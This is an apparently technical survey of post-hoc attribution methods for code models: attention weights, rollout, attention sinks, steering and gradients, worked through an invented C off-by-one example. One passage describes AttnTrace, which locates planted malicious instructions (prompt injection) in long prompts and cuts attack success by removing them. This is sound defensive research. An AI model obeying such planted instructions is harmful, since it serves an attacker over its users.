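# Post-hoc attribution for neural code models: attention, gradients, input perturbation and probes

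## What an attribution for a code model explains

A code model is a neural network, today usually a transformer, that takes source code or a programming task as input. Some code models complete or write programs, while others summarise them in English or classify them as, for example, "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Post-hoc attribution is the attempt to work out, after training, which parts of the input a particular output depended on. The result is usually a listing of the program with an attribution score for each piece of text, where a high score marks a piece that contributed a lot. Researchers derive these scores from the network's attention weights, from gradients, or from the effects of changing the input. For a related purpose, they train small separate models, called probes, on the network's internal vectors.

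Programmers want attributions partly because the models' outputs are coarse. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* that a typical detector flags a whole function, so the programmer still has to find the vulnerable line. They also worry that a detector can reach the right label through stylistic patterns unrelated to the flaw, which accuracy figures alone would not reveal.

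### Tokens, layers and program structure

A compiler and a code model split the same program into different pieces. The compiler follows the grammar, so `x+1` always gives an identifier, an operator and a literal, with or without spaces. The model's tokenizer uses a vocabulary of character sequences that were frequent in a large body of text, so its units, called tokens, can be fragments of an identifier or runs of punctuation. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) describes a vulnerability detector for C and C++ functions that receives the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul` as eight tokens: `un`, `Prem`, `ul`, `Sk`, `Image`, `To`, `Prem`, `ul`.

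A single space can change where a tokenizer splits code. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which is split into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot, which the programming language ignores, makes the tokens the dot and the whole word, and the model's translation of the program changed from wrong to right. The best model in the test, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between correct and incorrect output in 6.09% of the cases where a rewrite of this type changed the input. Token boundaries therefore affect a model's output, and an attribution score for `ial` applies to a fragment that no programmer wrote as a unit.

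The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token position's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Inside each layer, several heads mix information between positions. For each position, a head computes attention weights that add up to one and uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it can draw on. LineVul has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single function. Its hidden states have 768 numbers each. A linear classifier on top turns the result into a label. A model that writes code instead outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary and adds one token at a time.

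Programs also have structure that the token sequence only implies. A parser arranges the grammar's tokens into an abstract syntax tree (the syntax tree, for short), which represents the program as nested expressions, statements and blocks. Data flow is the relation between the place where a variable gets its value and the places that use the value. Both are visible in a small C function:

```c
1  int get(int *buf, unsigned n, unsigned i) {
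2      if (i <= n)
3          return buf[i];
4      return -1;
5  }
```

The array `buf` has n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1, so the test on line 2 should be `i < n`. The current test also allows i = n, which makes line 3 read one position past the end of the array. Suppose a detector labels this function vulnerable with probability 0.92 (the detector and the figure are invented).

In the syntax tree, `i`, `<=` and `n` are the leaves of one comparison, which is the condition of an if-statement that contains line 3. Data flow links the parameter `i` on line 1 to its uses on lines 2 and 3. The flaw depends on both lines 2 and 3. The repair belongs on line 2 but the illegal read happens on line 3, so competent reviewers could disagree about which is "the vulnerable line".

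### The target quantity

An attribution score is a contribution to a number called the target quantity, which someone has to choose first. For the detector, the natural choice is the score of the class "vulnerable". The detector takes a whole function as input and outputs this score, and any token in the function can receive credit for it.

Most existing attribution techniques come from work on encoder models, which process a complete input at once, and Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that these techniques fit token-by-token generation poorly. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, traces the problem to the question the techniques are asked to answer. Attribution scores have no definite meaning until someone chooses which of the model's scores to explain, what to hold fixed, which output to look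 at, what generation process the model uses, and which features may receive credit. Nguyen calls a full set of these choices an attribution contract.

To see what hangs on them, suppose that a code model wrote the faulty function in response to a request for element i of `buf` "if i is at most n". One possible target is the log-probability of a single generated token, the `<=` on line 2:

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

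Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The model wrote the signature and the opening `if (i`, but at this step they are also input. They may well receive most of the attribution, because some comparison operator is very likely after `if (i`. This explains what made `<=` predictable at that point, but an engineer probably wants to know whether the words "at most n" in the request led to the bad test. For that, one keeps the generated tokens in place and scores only the request. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from high scores on the model's own text that the prompt did not matter.

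Nguyen also measured how much the results of the two set-ups differ. A language model, OLMoE-1B-7B, answered 120 general-knowledge questions in at most 16 tokens each, and Nguyen computed scores with Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates gradients between an empty input and the real one. With all text eligible, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting markers the rest. With only the prompt eligible, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. It correlated with the earlier ranking at 0.63, and the two top-five lists overlapped by a little over half. These answers were short and in English. A generated function is longer and keeps reusing names that it introduced, so the share that falls on the model's own text is probably no smaller for code, but this is an untested guess.

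The target can also be the whole generated function, with the log-probabilities of its tokens added up:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Only the request receives credit here. The operator that makes the function unsafe is one of about thirty terms, so a phrase in the request that mattered only for `<=` can be obscured by words that determined the names and types. Some tools instead change the prompt, let the model write a new function, and measure how similar its text is to the original. Nguyen treats this as a different question from re-scoring the original output. The difference matters for code because `i < n` and `i <= n` are nearly identical as text, but only the first is safe.

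Even for a single token, the scale matters. The network first computes a raw score, the logit $z_v$, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Nguyen attributed the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token and got three different rankings of the prompt, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The gradients make clear why the logit and the log-probability part ways:

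$$\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p(v)\,\nabla z_v$$

An input token that raises the logits of `<=` and `<` alike gets credit when the target is the logit of `<=`, but much less when the target is its log-probability, because normalization subtracts what the likely alternatives have in common. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote `<=` rather than `<` can use the difference between the two log-probabilities as the target. Nguyen cites earlier work in which such contrasts gave more interpretable attributions.

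An attribution can also hold part of the model's computation fixed. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change as Integrated Gradients moves from the empty input to the real one. In theory, the scores add up to the total change in output between these two inputs. When the selection was recomputed at every step, their sum missed this change by a median of 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Freezing the selection reduced the median error to 37% and 17%.

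### Faithful and plausible

Even when it is clear what the attribution scores are meant to explain, they can be wrong about it. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it matches what a person would consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were confusing the two. The distinction is still in use, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) organises its discussion of evaluating explanations around it.

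Suppose the detector learned from its training data that functions with a parameter called `buf` are often vulnerable, and that its output for the C function would be the same with `<` instead of `<=` on line 2. High scores on `<=` would then be plausible enough to satisfy a security analyst, but unfaithful. A correct attribution would give `buf` high scores, even though that would look like nonsense to the analyst.

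Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that user studies do not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation. Their imagined system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People will make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct outputs, even though none of the highlights has anything to do with the model's computation. They conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made answer keys, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

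The second prohibition is awkward for vulnerability detection, where datasets with marked vulnerable lines are the obvious yardstick. In an example from Pintore and colleagues, a detector built on CodeBERT, a small encoder model for code, correctly labels a real function vulnerable. The flaw is on line 4, but the attribution highlights lines 3 and 5. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the detector used the wrong lines or the attribution method misidentified the lines it used. Pintore and colleagues treat such cases as evidence about detectors, which is reasonable only as far as one trusts the attribution scores. Because they consider raw attention unreliable, they also compute the scores with two other methods.

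Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must leave something out. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Measuring this requires formal tests, which have their own problems when the input is a program.

### From token scores to lines and syntax nodes

Hardly anyone reviews code token by token, so most tools combine token scores into scores for larger units, such as lines or syntax-tree nodes. LineVul splits the token sequence at newline characters and adds up the scores in each line. Pintore and colleagues do the same, giving line $l$ the score $r_l = \sum_i r_{l,i}$, where $r_{l,i}$ is the score of its $i$-th token. Averaging is the common choice for syntax trees. *Protocode* (2025) describes giving each node the model's average confidence in its tokens, and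 the same calculation works for any token score.

The choice can change which line a reviewer looks at. This example uses the same C function, counts each grammar token as one model token, and gives the tokens invented scores that add up to 1. On line 2, `<=` gets 0.20 and the other five tokens share 0.14. The fourteen tokens of the signature get 0.03 each.

| Line | Tokens | Sum | Average | Largest single score |
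|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `int get(int *buf, unsigned n, unsigned i) {` | 14 | **0.42** | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| 2 `if (i <= n)` | 6 | 0.34 | 0.057 | **0.20** |
| 3 `return buf[i];` | 6 | 0.12 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| 4 `return -1;` | 4 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 5 `}` | 1 | 0.08 | **0.080** | 0.08 |

Summing the token scores on each line ranks the signature first only because it is long. Averaging them ranks the closing brace first because its single middling score isn't averaged with lower ones. Only taking the largest token score ranks line 2 first, but in another function one noisy token could determine the ranking under that rule. When a method produces negative scores, a line with both strong positive and strong negative scores can sum to nearly zero and look irrelevant.

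Syntax nodes are also difficult to match to tokens, because a token can straddle two of them. Esmaeili (2026) gives an explicit rule for this in *TokenScope*. The tool records a model's confidence, uncertainty and attention weights while it writes code, and groups them by token, expression, statement, line or block. A syntax node is a candidate for a token if the token lies inside the node or overlaps its start or end. If there are several candidates, the token is assigned to the one ranked highest on a predefined priority list, which puts identifiers above delimiters, for example.

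A tokenizer might turn `buf[i]` into `buf`, `[i` and `]`. (Li and colleagues list a real case of this sort, where `[vowels` begins with the token `[v`.) The middle token is inside the indexing expression and covers both a bracket and an identifier. Under Esmaeili's example priority, its score goes to the identifier. If a detector were sensitive to indexing into memory, a chart by node type would then show this as sensitivity to the name `i`. Splitting the score between the two nodes would be no less arbitrary, so it is sensible to know the rule before reading the chart. The tool can currently analyze only Python code, and the analysis can fail on incomplete or invalid programs, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

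### One output or a model's habits

The scores in the table would be a local explanation, which concerns one output. A global explanation describes what a model tends to do across many programs. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025) build a global explanation by pooling local ones. For each token that a small Python model (110 million parameters) generates, they find a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the prediction. They sort those tokens into syntax categories and summarise the results over 12,000 generated sequences. Indentation and punctuation appear far more often than conditional logic, but raw counts favour categories that are common in programs, as punctuation is.

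Khati and colleagues defend the pooling by calculating Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy falls from 18–21 bits for tokens to about 10 bits for categories, which they take as evidence that the categories capture real structure in the model's behaviour. But merging items into groups can never raise entropy, so a senseless grouping would lower it too. A comparison with random categories of the same sizes would be more convincing.

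*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) instead clusters the hidden states of tokens from many programs into groups that a person can label, then uses the labels to enrich local attributions. With either approach, it is risky to infer the reason for a single prediction from the model's general behavior. For example, a detector that responds to comparison operators in most functions may have flagged a particular function because of `buf`.

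### What each family measures

Attention weights measure the share that one position receives when a head gathers information for another. Gradients measure how fast the target quantity changes when an input token's vector changes slightly. Input perturbation measures the change in the target quantity when part of the program is removed, masked or rewritten. Probes measure how well a separate model can predict a property, such as a token's syntactic role, from the hidden states.

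A probe does not explain a model's output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. Success would show that the information reached the surface, but not that the pond used it. They are nearly as cautious about attention weights, which are the most tempting place to start because they come directly from the model's own computation.

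## Attention weights as indicators of what the model used

Attention weights cost almost nothing to collect from a model whose parameters are public. Each head turns the vector at every position into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head compares the query from $i$ with the key from every position $j$ it can draw on, and converts the results into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Its output $o_i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

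$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Suppose that in one head of the vulnerability detector, the attention weight from `return` to `buf` is 0.4. That head's update at `return` then includes 0.4 times the value vector of `buf`. This alone does not show that the model relied on `buf`.

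### From attention tables to one score per token

A detector built like LineVul produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single function, but a heat map shows one number per token, so whoever makes the map must choose which layers and heads to use or how to combine them. Averaging is the simplest method, but it hides specialised heads. If one head in twelve gives `<=` a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.075.

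The analyst must also choose which row of the table to read. Each row holds the weights that one position assigns. If a classifier takes its label from the final vector at a single position, that position's row in the last layer is a natural choice. For generated code, the relevant row is that of the position before the token being explained. If a model generated the `<=` on line 2, it predicted that token from the vector at the preceding `i`, so the weights in the `<=` row affect only later tokens.

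Another option is to add up the columns, which gives the total weight each token receives. In a model that works from left to right, this favours early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Suppose such a model reads the 31 tokens of the C function, and each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The first `int` then receives a total of about 4.03 and the closing brace about 0.03. The heat map would highlight the signature even though the attention is uninformative.

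Even a well-chosen row in the last layer has a problem. By then every position holds a mixture of information from elsewhere, so a large weight on the closing brace might pass on something that the brace collected from `<=`. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to follow these indirect routes. Rollout averages the heads in each layer into one table $A^{(l)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ because each position also keeps its old vector, and halves the sum so that the rows still add up to one. It then multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

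$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

For example, a two-layer detector might read its label from a position C. In layer 1, the brace puts 0.6 of its attention on `<=` and 0.4 on itself, while C attends only to itself. In layer 2, C puts 0.8 on the brace and 0.2 on itself. Using only the last layer's attention gives `<=` a score of 0. Rollout gives it 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, compared with 0.28 for the brace and 0.60 for C.

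The factor of one half is an assumption, since the old vector and the heads' output may not matter equally. Rollout also leaves out the other computations in each layer. Rollout's entries are never negative, so they don't show whether a token raised or lowered the score for "vulnerable".

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

The formula for $o_i$ multiplies each weight by a value vector, which a heat map of weights doesn't show. Suppose a head gives `buf` a weight of 0.7 and `<=` a weight of 0.3, but the value vector of `buf` has length 0.1 and that of `<=` has length 1. Then `buf` adds a vector of length 0.07 to the output, while `<=` adds one of length 0.3, over four times as long, despite having less than half the weight.

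Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) made this point about models of English in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and proposed measuring $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the weighted vector after the head has transformed it. Saad and Sharma (2023) applied the idea to code in *Naturalness of Attention*, an initial study of CodeBERT on Java and Python programs. They found that these lengths captured syntactic structure better than the attention weights alone. Agreement with syntax is only an indirect test of what the model used, because CodeBERT's outputs might not depend on the tokens with long vectors. Still, the result suggests that analyses of weights alone have misjudged what some heads do.

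A vector's length also doesn't measure its contribution to the target quantity, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the label.

### What attention follows in code models

Early researchers mostly checked whether attention in code models agrees with program structure. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan et al., 2022) treats two tokens as related if they belong to the same small piece of the syntax tree. It reports that large attention weights mostly connect related tokens, most clearly in the last two layers. Wan and colleagues also used probes and found signs of syntax. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced *CAT-probing*, which scores how well high attention between two tokens matches a short distance between them in the syntax tree. Before computing the score, they filter out token types that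 receive too little attention.

In both studies, the researchers decided beforehand which weights to count. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand and colleagues, 2024) found that this decision can determine the conclusion. Its method treats every weight above a cut-off as a predicted link between two tokens and compares the predicted links with the real ones in the program. Wan and colleagues had used a cut-off of 0.3, which discards over 99.5% of all weights. Since the weights from one position add up to one, no position can have more than three links above 0.3. At this cut-off, a large share of the predicted links were real (high precision), but the attention recovered only a small share of the real links (low recall).

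Even the high precision was weak evidence that the heads had learned grammar. Under this definition of relatedness, a token is always related to the next one unless a line break separates them, so a head can get excellent precision just by giving its weight to the next token. Anand and colleagues found that the heads with the best precision often did this.

They lowered the cut-off to 0.05, which gave the best balance of precision and recall. With this cut-off, and with heads selected for that balance, the later layers of encoder models such as CodeBERT no longer performed best and recovered fewer relations than the earlier layers, which contradicts Wan and colleagues. Overall, the models' attention recovered 30–40% of the syntactic relations and around half of the data-flow relations.

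Anand and colleagues divided tokens into identifiers and syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. Attention linked tokens within each group but largely missed the relations between the two groups. They counted how many links had to be added or deleted to turn the attention graph into the syntax graph. The full syntax graph required 1.5 to 2 times as many changes per token as a graph with only the relations among syntactic tokens. In one Python example, attention from `if` went to the related keyword `is` but not to the variable `ignore`, whose value the condition tests.

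If the same holds for C (the study covered only Python), an attention map of the example function would connect the three occurrences of `i`, and perhaps `if` with `<=`, but not `<=` with the `i` and `n` it compares. The bug is in that comparison, so an analyst could easily conclude from the map that the detector had missed it.

Anand and colleagues conclude, partly from a separate analysis of hidden states, that these models cannot reason about which path a program will take. The attention results give that conclusion little support. They use only the best single head in each layer, so they can miss a relation that is spread weakly across several heads. The analysis also averages attention over the pieces of a split token, which may understate attention to identifiers because tokenizers often split them. An identifier in four pieces that receives 0.03 on each has a total weight of 0.12 but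 an average of 0.03, which is below the cut-off, while a bracket with 0.06 passes. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because the analysis still found links between identifiers, which are averaged in the same way.

A model that writes better code does not necessarily have attention that matches the program's structure more closely. CodeRL is a version of CodeT5 trained further with feedback from test cases. It writes much better code than CodeT5, but its attention recovered no more of the program's relations.

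### Attention by type of token

Other work sums attention by token type. In *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022) studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model whose training also used data flow. They fine-tuned both to summarise methods in English, translate Java into C#, and repair Java code. For every token the model generated, they summed the attention weights on each of seven types of input token. They then divided each total by the number of tokens of that type and rescaled the results to add up to 100.

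This division has a large effect. The table gives the result for CodeBERT summarising Java code. The last column undoes the division by multiplying the published scores by the published token counts.

| Type of input token | Attention per token (rescaled) | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Method name | **39.4%** | 7.1% |
| Input variables | 13.9% | 8.6% |
| Type identifiers | 13.1% | 11.5% |
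| Method calls | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Local variables | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Language keywords | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Others (punctuation, constants and so on) | 7.5% | **46.7%** |

The model gives the method name the most attention per token, but in total, punctuation and constants received between six and seven times as much as the name. Both columns are legitimate, but they measure different things, and writers who describe what a model "focuses on" rarely specify which one they mean.

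Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues expected names to matter most for summaries and structure to matter most for translation. The per-token scores fit this expectation. For CodeBERT, structural tokens got 51% in translation but only 29% in Java summaries. They take this as a sign that the models mostly learn what they should, but this is an argument from plausibility, and their own accuracy figures give reason to doubt it. When summarising Python, GraphCodeBERT gave 75% of its normalised attention to names, compared with 68% for CodeBERT. Yet its summaries scored only about 4 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, while CodeBERT's scored about 19.

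They also looked at programs that should have been easy but that the models handled badly. In translation, structural tokens received about 8 percentage points less attention in these cases than overall, and the paper concludes that models do poorly when they fail to attend to the important categories. But around half of these failures were programs with fewer than 20 tokens, which made up only a very small part of the dataset, so the difference in attention may simply reflect a different mix of programs.

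### Sinks, delimiters and newlines

A low average for punctuation can hide a few delimiters with very high weights. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive high weight regardless of their content. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) found that language models give heavy weight to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They argue that because a head's weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to gather must still put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are available to every later position. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still gave the line breaks heavy weight and predicted the text nearly as well. A generator's large weight on the `int` that opens the C function may therefore be due to the token's position rather than its content.

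Delimiters in the middle of a text are harder to interpret. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops. They suspect the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. A semicolon, closing brace or newline could do the same for a statement, and then a large weight on the semicolon after `return buf[i]` would reflect the whole statement. The heat map would look the same if the semicolon were only a sink, in which case its weight would reflect nothing about the program.

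The lengths of the transformed vectors can help separate these cases. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT, a language model for English, gives much weight to separator markers, commas and full stops, but their vectors are short and so add little. If a semicolon carried a summary of its statement, its vector should be longer. The answer might also differ between programming languages, because a newline normally ends a statement in Python but usually only affects layout in C.

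Sinks also add to the trouble with averaged line scores, which already favour a closing brace on a line of its own.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against using attention heat maps to explain predictions. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks, an older type of language model, with an attention layer on top, mostly to classify English texts. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word. They also often found very different weights for the same input that left the prediction almost unchanged. If one heat map highlights `<=`, another highlights `buf`, and the output is the same under both, it is hard to argue that the first map explains the output.

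In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time without changing the rest of the network. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights that no trained model would produce are weak evidence about a trained model. They therefore trained complete rival models to give similar predictions with different attention. They also inserted the weights from both kinds of model into a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this network more than the rival weights, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered for the task.

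Wiegreffe and Pinter also disputed Jain and Wallace's assumption that a good explanation must be the only one available, accepting that several different accounts can each be reasonable. However, they found that on some datasets a model with equal weights on all words did about as well as one with learned weights, and there the learned weights can hardly explain the predictions.

Whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether "explanation" means a faithful account of one output or useful information about the task. Someone who needs to know why a detector flagged a particular function needs the faithful account, and Jain and Wallace's doubts still apply there. Their experiments used networks with one layer of attention, so the results don't transfer directly to transformers, which have many. But the extra layers offer little reassurance, because each additional table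 of weights raises the problems of mixing and aggregation again. The answer can also depend on how attention is computed, and Kou and colleagues compared twelve methods of doing so for a code model.

### Finding the text behind an output

More recent researchers mostly use attention for purposes whose success they can check directly. Wang and colleagues try to find the passages in a long prompt that made a model produce an attacker's chosen output. They start from the average weight that the $|Y|$ tokens of the output $Y$ give to an input token $x_i$, over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

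$$s(x_i) = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{|Y|} \alpha^{(l,h)}(y_j, x_i)$$

Averaging this score over all the tokens of a passage works only moderately well. The weights on most tokens are noisy, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest in each passage. Attention is also spread out when several passages could each have caused the output, so none of them stands out. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer of these passages appear together.

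In a test on a question-answering dataset with five planted instructions per prompt, 99% of the passages that AttnTrace picked were malicious, compared with 77% for a plain average of attention weights. With three planted instructions per prompt, removing the passages AttnTrace picked reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. This drop is much better evidence than the weights themselves, because it shows that the output depended on the removed text.

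Wang and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter in support of treating average weights as contributions, which is more than that paper establishes. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-5, a closed model whose attention weights are not released. They fed its output to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and used that model's attention instead. Removing the selected passages lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This helps an investigator find the relevant text, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's computation, because Llama's attention weights can't be a record of what happened inside GPT-5.

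Their main experiments used English text, but dispersion could be worse in code because programs repeat identifiers. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the weight that any of $m$ important tokens can receive, which is $1/m$ when the tokens have identical keys. The parameter `i` occurs three times in the C function. If its keys were identical, no occurrence could receive more than a third of a head's attention, and an unimportant token that occurs once might receive more attention than any of them. In practice the keys differ with context, but it seems sensible to add up the weights on a variable's occurrences before comparing it with anything else.

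### Predicting that generated code is wrong

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, use attention to predict whether generated code will fail its tests, without running it. They call such code hallucinated and hypothesize that the model's attention has drifted away from the prompt. They treat each head's attention weights as a graph in which the distance between two tokens is one minus the weight. The prompt tokens start as a single cluster, and the method adds links from shortest to longest, recording the distance at which each generated token joins. The first feature is the sum of these distances, and a larger sum means that the code is less closely connected to the prompt. For example, if three generated tokens join through weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the sum is 1.5. A second feature tracks loops in the graph in a similar way.

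A classifier receives these features from every head, along with the average attention weight from a token to itself, and learns from programs that passed or failed their tests. On programs that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it reached a ROC-AUC of 86.4. This is the percentage chance that it ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50. Program length alone gave 58.5. On BigCodeBench, which is closer to practical programming, CodeTD scored 69.2.

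Developers could use the classifier to choose among several candidate programs. When Voronkova and colleagues picked the highest-scoring candidate for each HumanEval problem, DeepSeek-Coder's success rate rose from 39% to 57%. The classifier is less dependable when it is trained on one set of problems and tested on another. In that setting, it scored only 56.9 on HumanEval programs by another model, Magicoder, while the average log-probability of the generated tokens scored 69.8.

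Voronkova and colleagues' method doesn't explain why a program is wrong, and they acknowledge that it cannot locate the bug. It also works with attention from a model that didn't write the code, so at least part of the signal must come from the text of the prompt and program. The drift hypothesis is less well supported than the method's accuracy, because the paper describes high scores as a sign of detachment in one place and low scores in another. The classifier's success doesn't show which is right, since a classifier can use a feature in either direction.

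The hypothesis also does not cover errors that come from the prompt itself, as the C function illustrates. If the request asked for element i "if i is at most n", then `<=` follows the prompt exactly. Strong attention between `<=` and that phrase would be appropriate, but the function would still read past the end of the array.

### Steering attention

It is also possible to change the weights while the model runs. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, do this for obfuscated programs, which behave like the originals but are deliberately hard to read. Their method, CodeSteer, uses program analysis to find the tokens on a path of dependencies from the program's inputs to its outputs. These tokens receive a high relevance $p_j$, and CodeSteer recalculates the weights in about a quarter of the heads in some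 late layers:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,(p_j + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}{\sum_m \alpha_{im}\,(p_m + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means stronger steering, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents numerical problems.

The models had to decide whether statements about a Java program's output were true. On programs from a Java version of HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B was right on the first attempt in 76.5% of cases with the original code and 64.0% with the obfuscated code. Steering raised its accuracy on the obfuscated code to 77.4%. Renaming identifiers lowered accuracy by far the most, to 40.2%, and steering raised it to 78.3%. Gains could be much smaller elsewhere, and DeepSeek-6.7B recovered only 28% of its loss on another dataset. Telling Qwen2.5-7B in the prompt to concentrate on the same tokens also raised its accuracy, but only to 73.0%.

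These results show that attention weights affect what the model does, which a heat map alone cannot show. They don't establish that the model originally failed because it gave those tokens too little attention. Rong and colleagues found that steering also leads to longer written reasoning, and the extra steps could account for some of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B also did slightly better on steered obfuscated code than on the original programs, which would not be expected if steering only repaired the damage from obfuscation.

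Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, come closer to an attribution, because they steer attention towards one part of a prompt at a time and measure the effect. They want to find out which requirements in a programming task a set of tests covers. If a requirement's share of attention $\psi$ is below a target $\psi^*$, they add $\log(\psi^*/\psi)$ to its raw attention scores before the softmax. With their target of 0.1, a share of 0.02 rises to about 0.093. They then ask the model whether a given test follows from the task description. If the boost sufficiently raises the model's confidence that it does, the test counts as covering that requirement.

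One example is a function that averages the integers from n to m and should return −1 if n is greater than m. Two ordinary tests can execute every line of an implementation that omits the special case. The new measure flags the special case as untested because it is based on the prompt.

They also gave a language model the gaps in coverage and asked it to write more tests. Tests based on prompt coverage detected 49% of the faulty programs from HumanEval, compared with 18% for tests based on uncovered lines of code. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attention, because the model received the annotated task description for prompt coverage but the faulty implementation for line coverage. Seeing the faulty implementation can lead the model to write tests that expect the faulty behaviour.

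The same procedure could test whether the phrase "at most n" led a model to write `<=`, by boosting the attention on the phrase and measuring the change in the log-probability of `<=`. An increase would show that the operator is sensitive to attention on those words, but the original run might have produced it for a different reason, such as a general tendency to write `<=` in bounds checks. Tambon and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measure, that attention may not reflect the model's reasoning.

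## Gradient attribution

Steering involves changing a model's attention and measuring how the output responds. A gradient gives the response to a very small change without actually making the change. Analysts compute it with backpropagation, the procedure already used to train neural networks, which works backwards from the output to find the derivative of the target quantity with respect to the input. One backward pass covers every token, so gradients take little compute even for long programs.

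### From derivatives to token scores

It is impossible to differentiate with respect to the text `<=`, because text doesn't vary continuously. Analysts instead use the token's embedding, the vector that represents it where it enters the network. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $F$ is the target quantity, the gradient $g_i = \partial F/\partial x_i$ has one entry for each entry of the embedding. In a model like LineVul, that makes 768 derivatives per token. A heat map needs a single number, and there are two common ways to get one:

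$$\text{saliency}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert, \qquad \text{input}\times\text{gradient}_i = x_i \cdot g_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

Saliency is the norm of the gradient. It measures how strongly $F$ changes under the most effective small change in the embedding, and it is never negative. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products, so a token can count for or against the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to inspecting a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. The sum is a linear estimate of how much $F$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

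The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose the embedding of `<=` had only two entries, (2, 1), and its gradient were (0.3, −0.5). Its saliency would be about 0.58, but input times gradient would be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The operator would stand out in a heat map of saliency but barely show in one of input times gradient.

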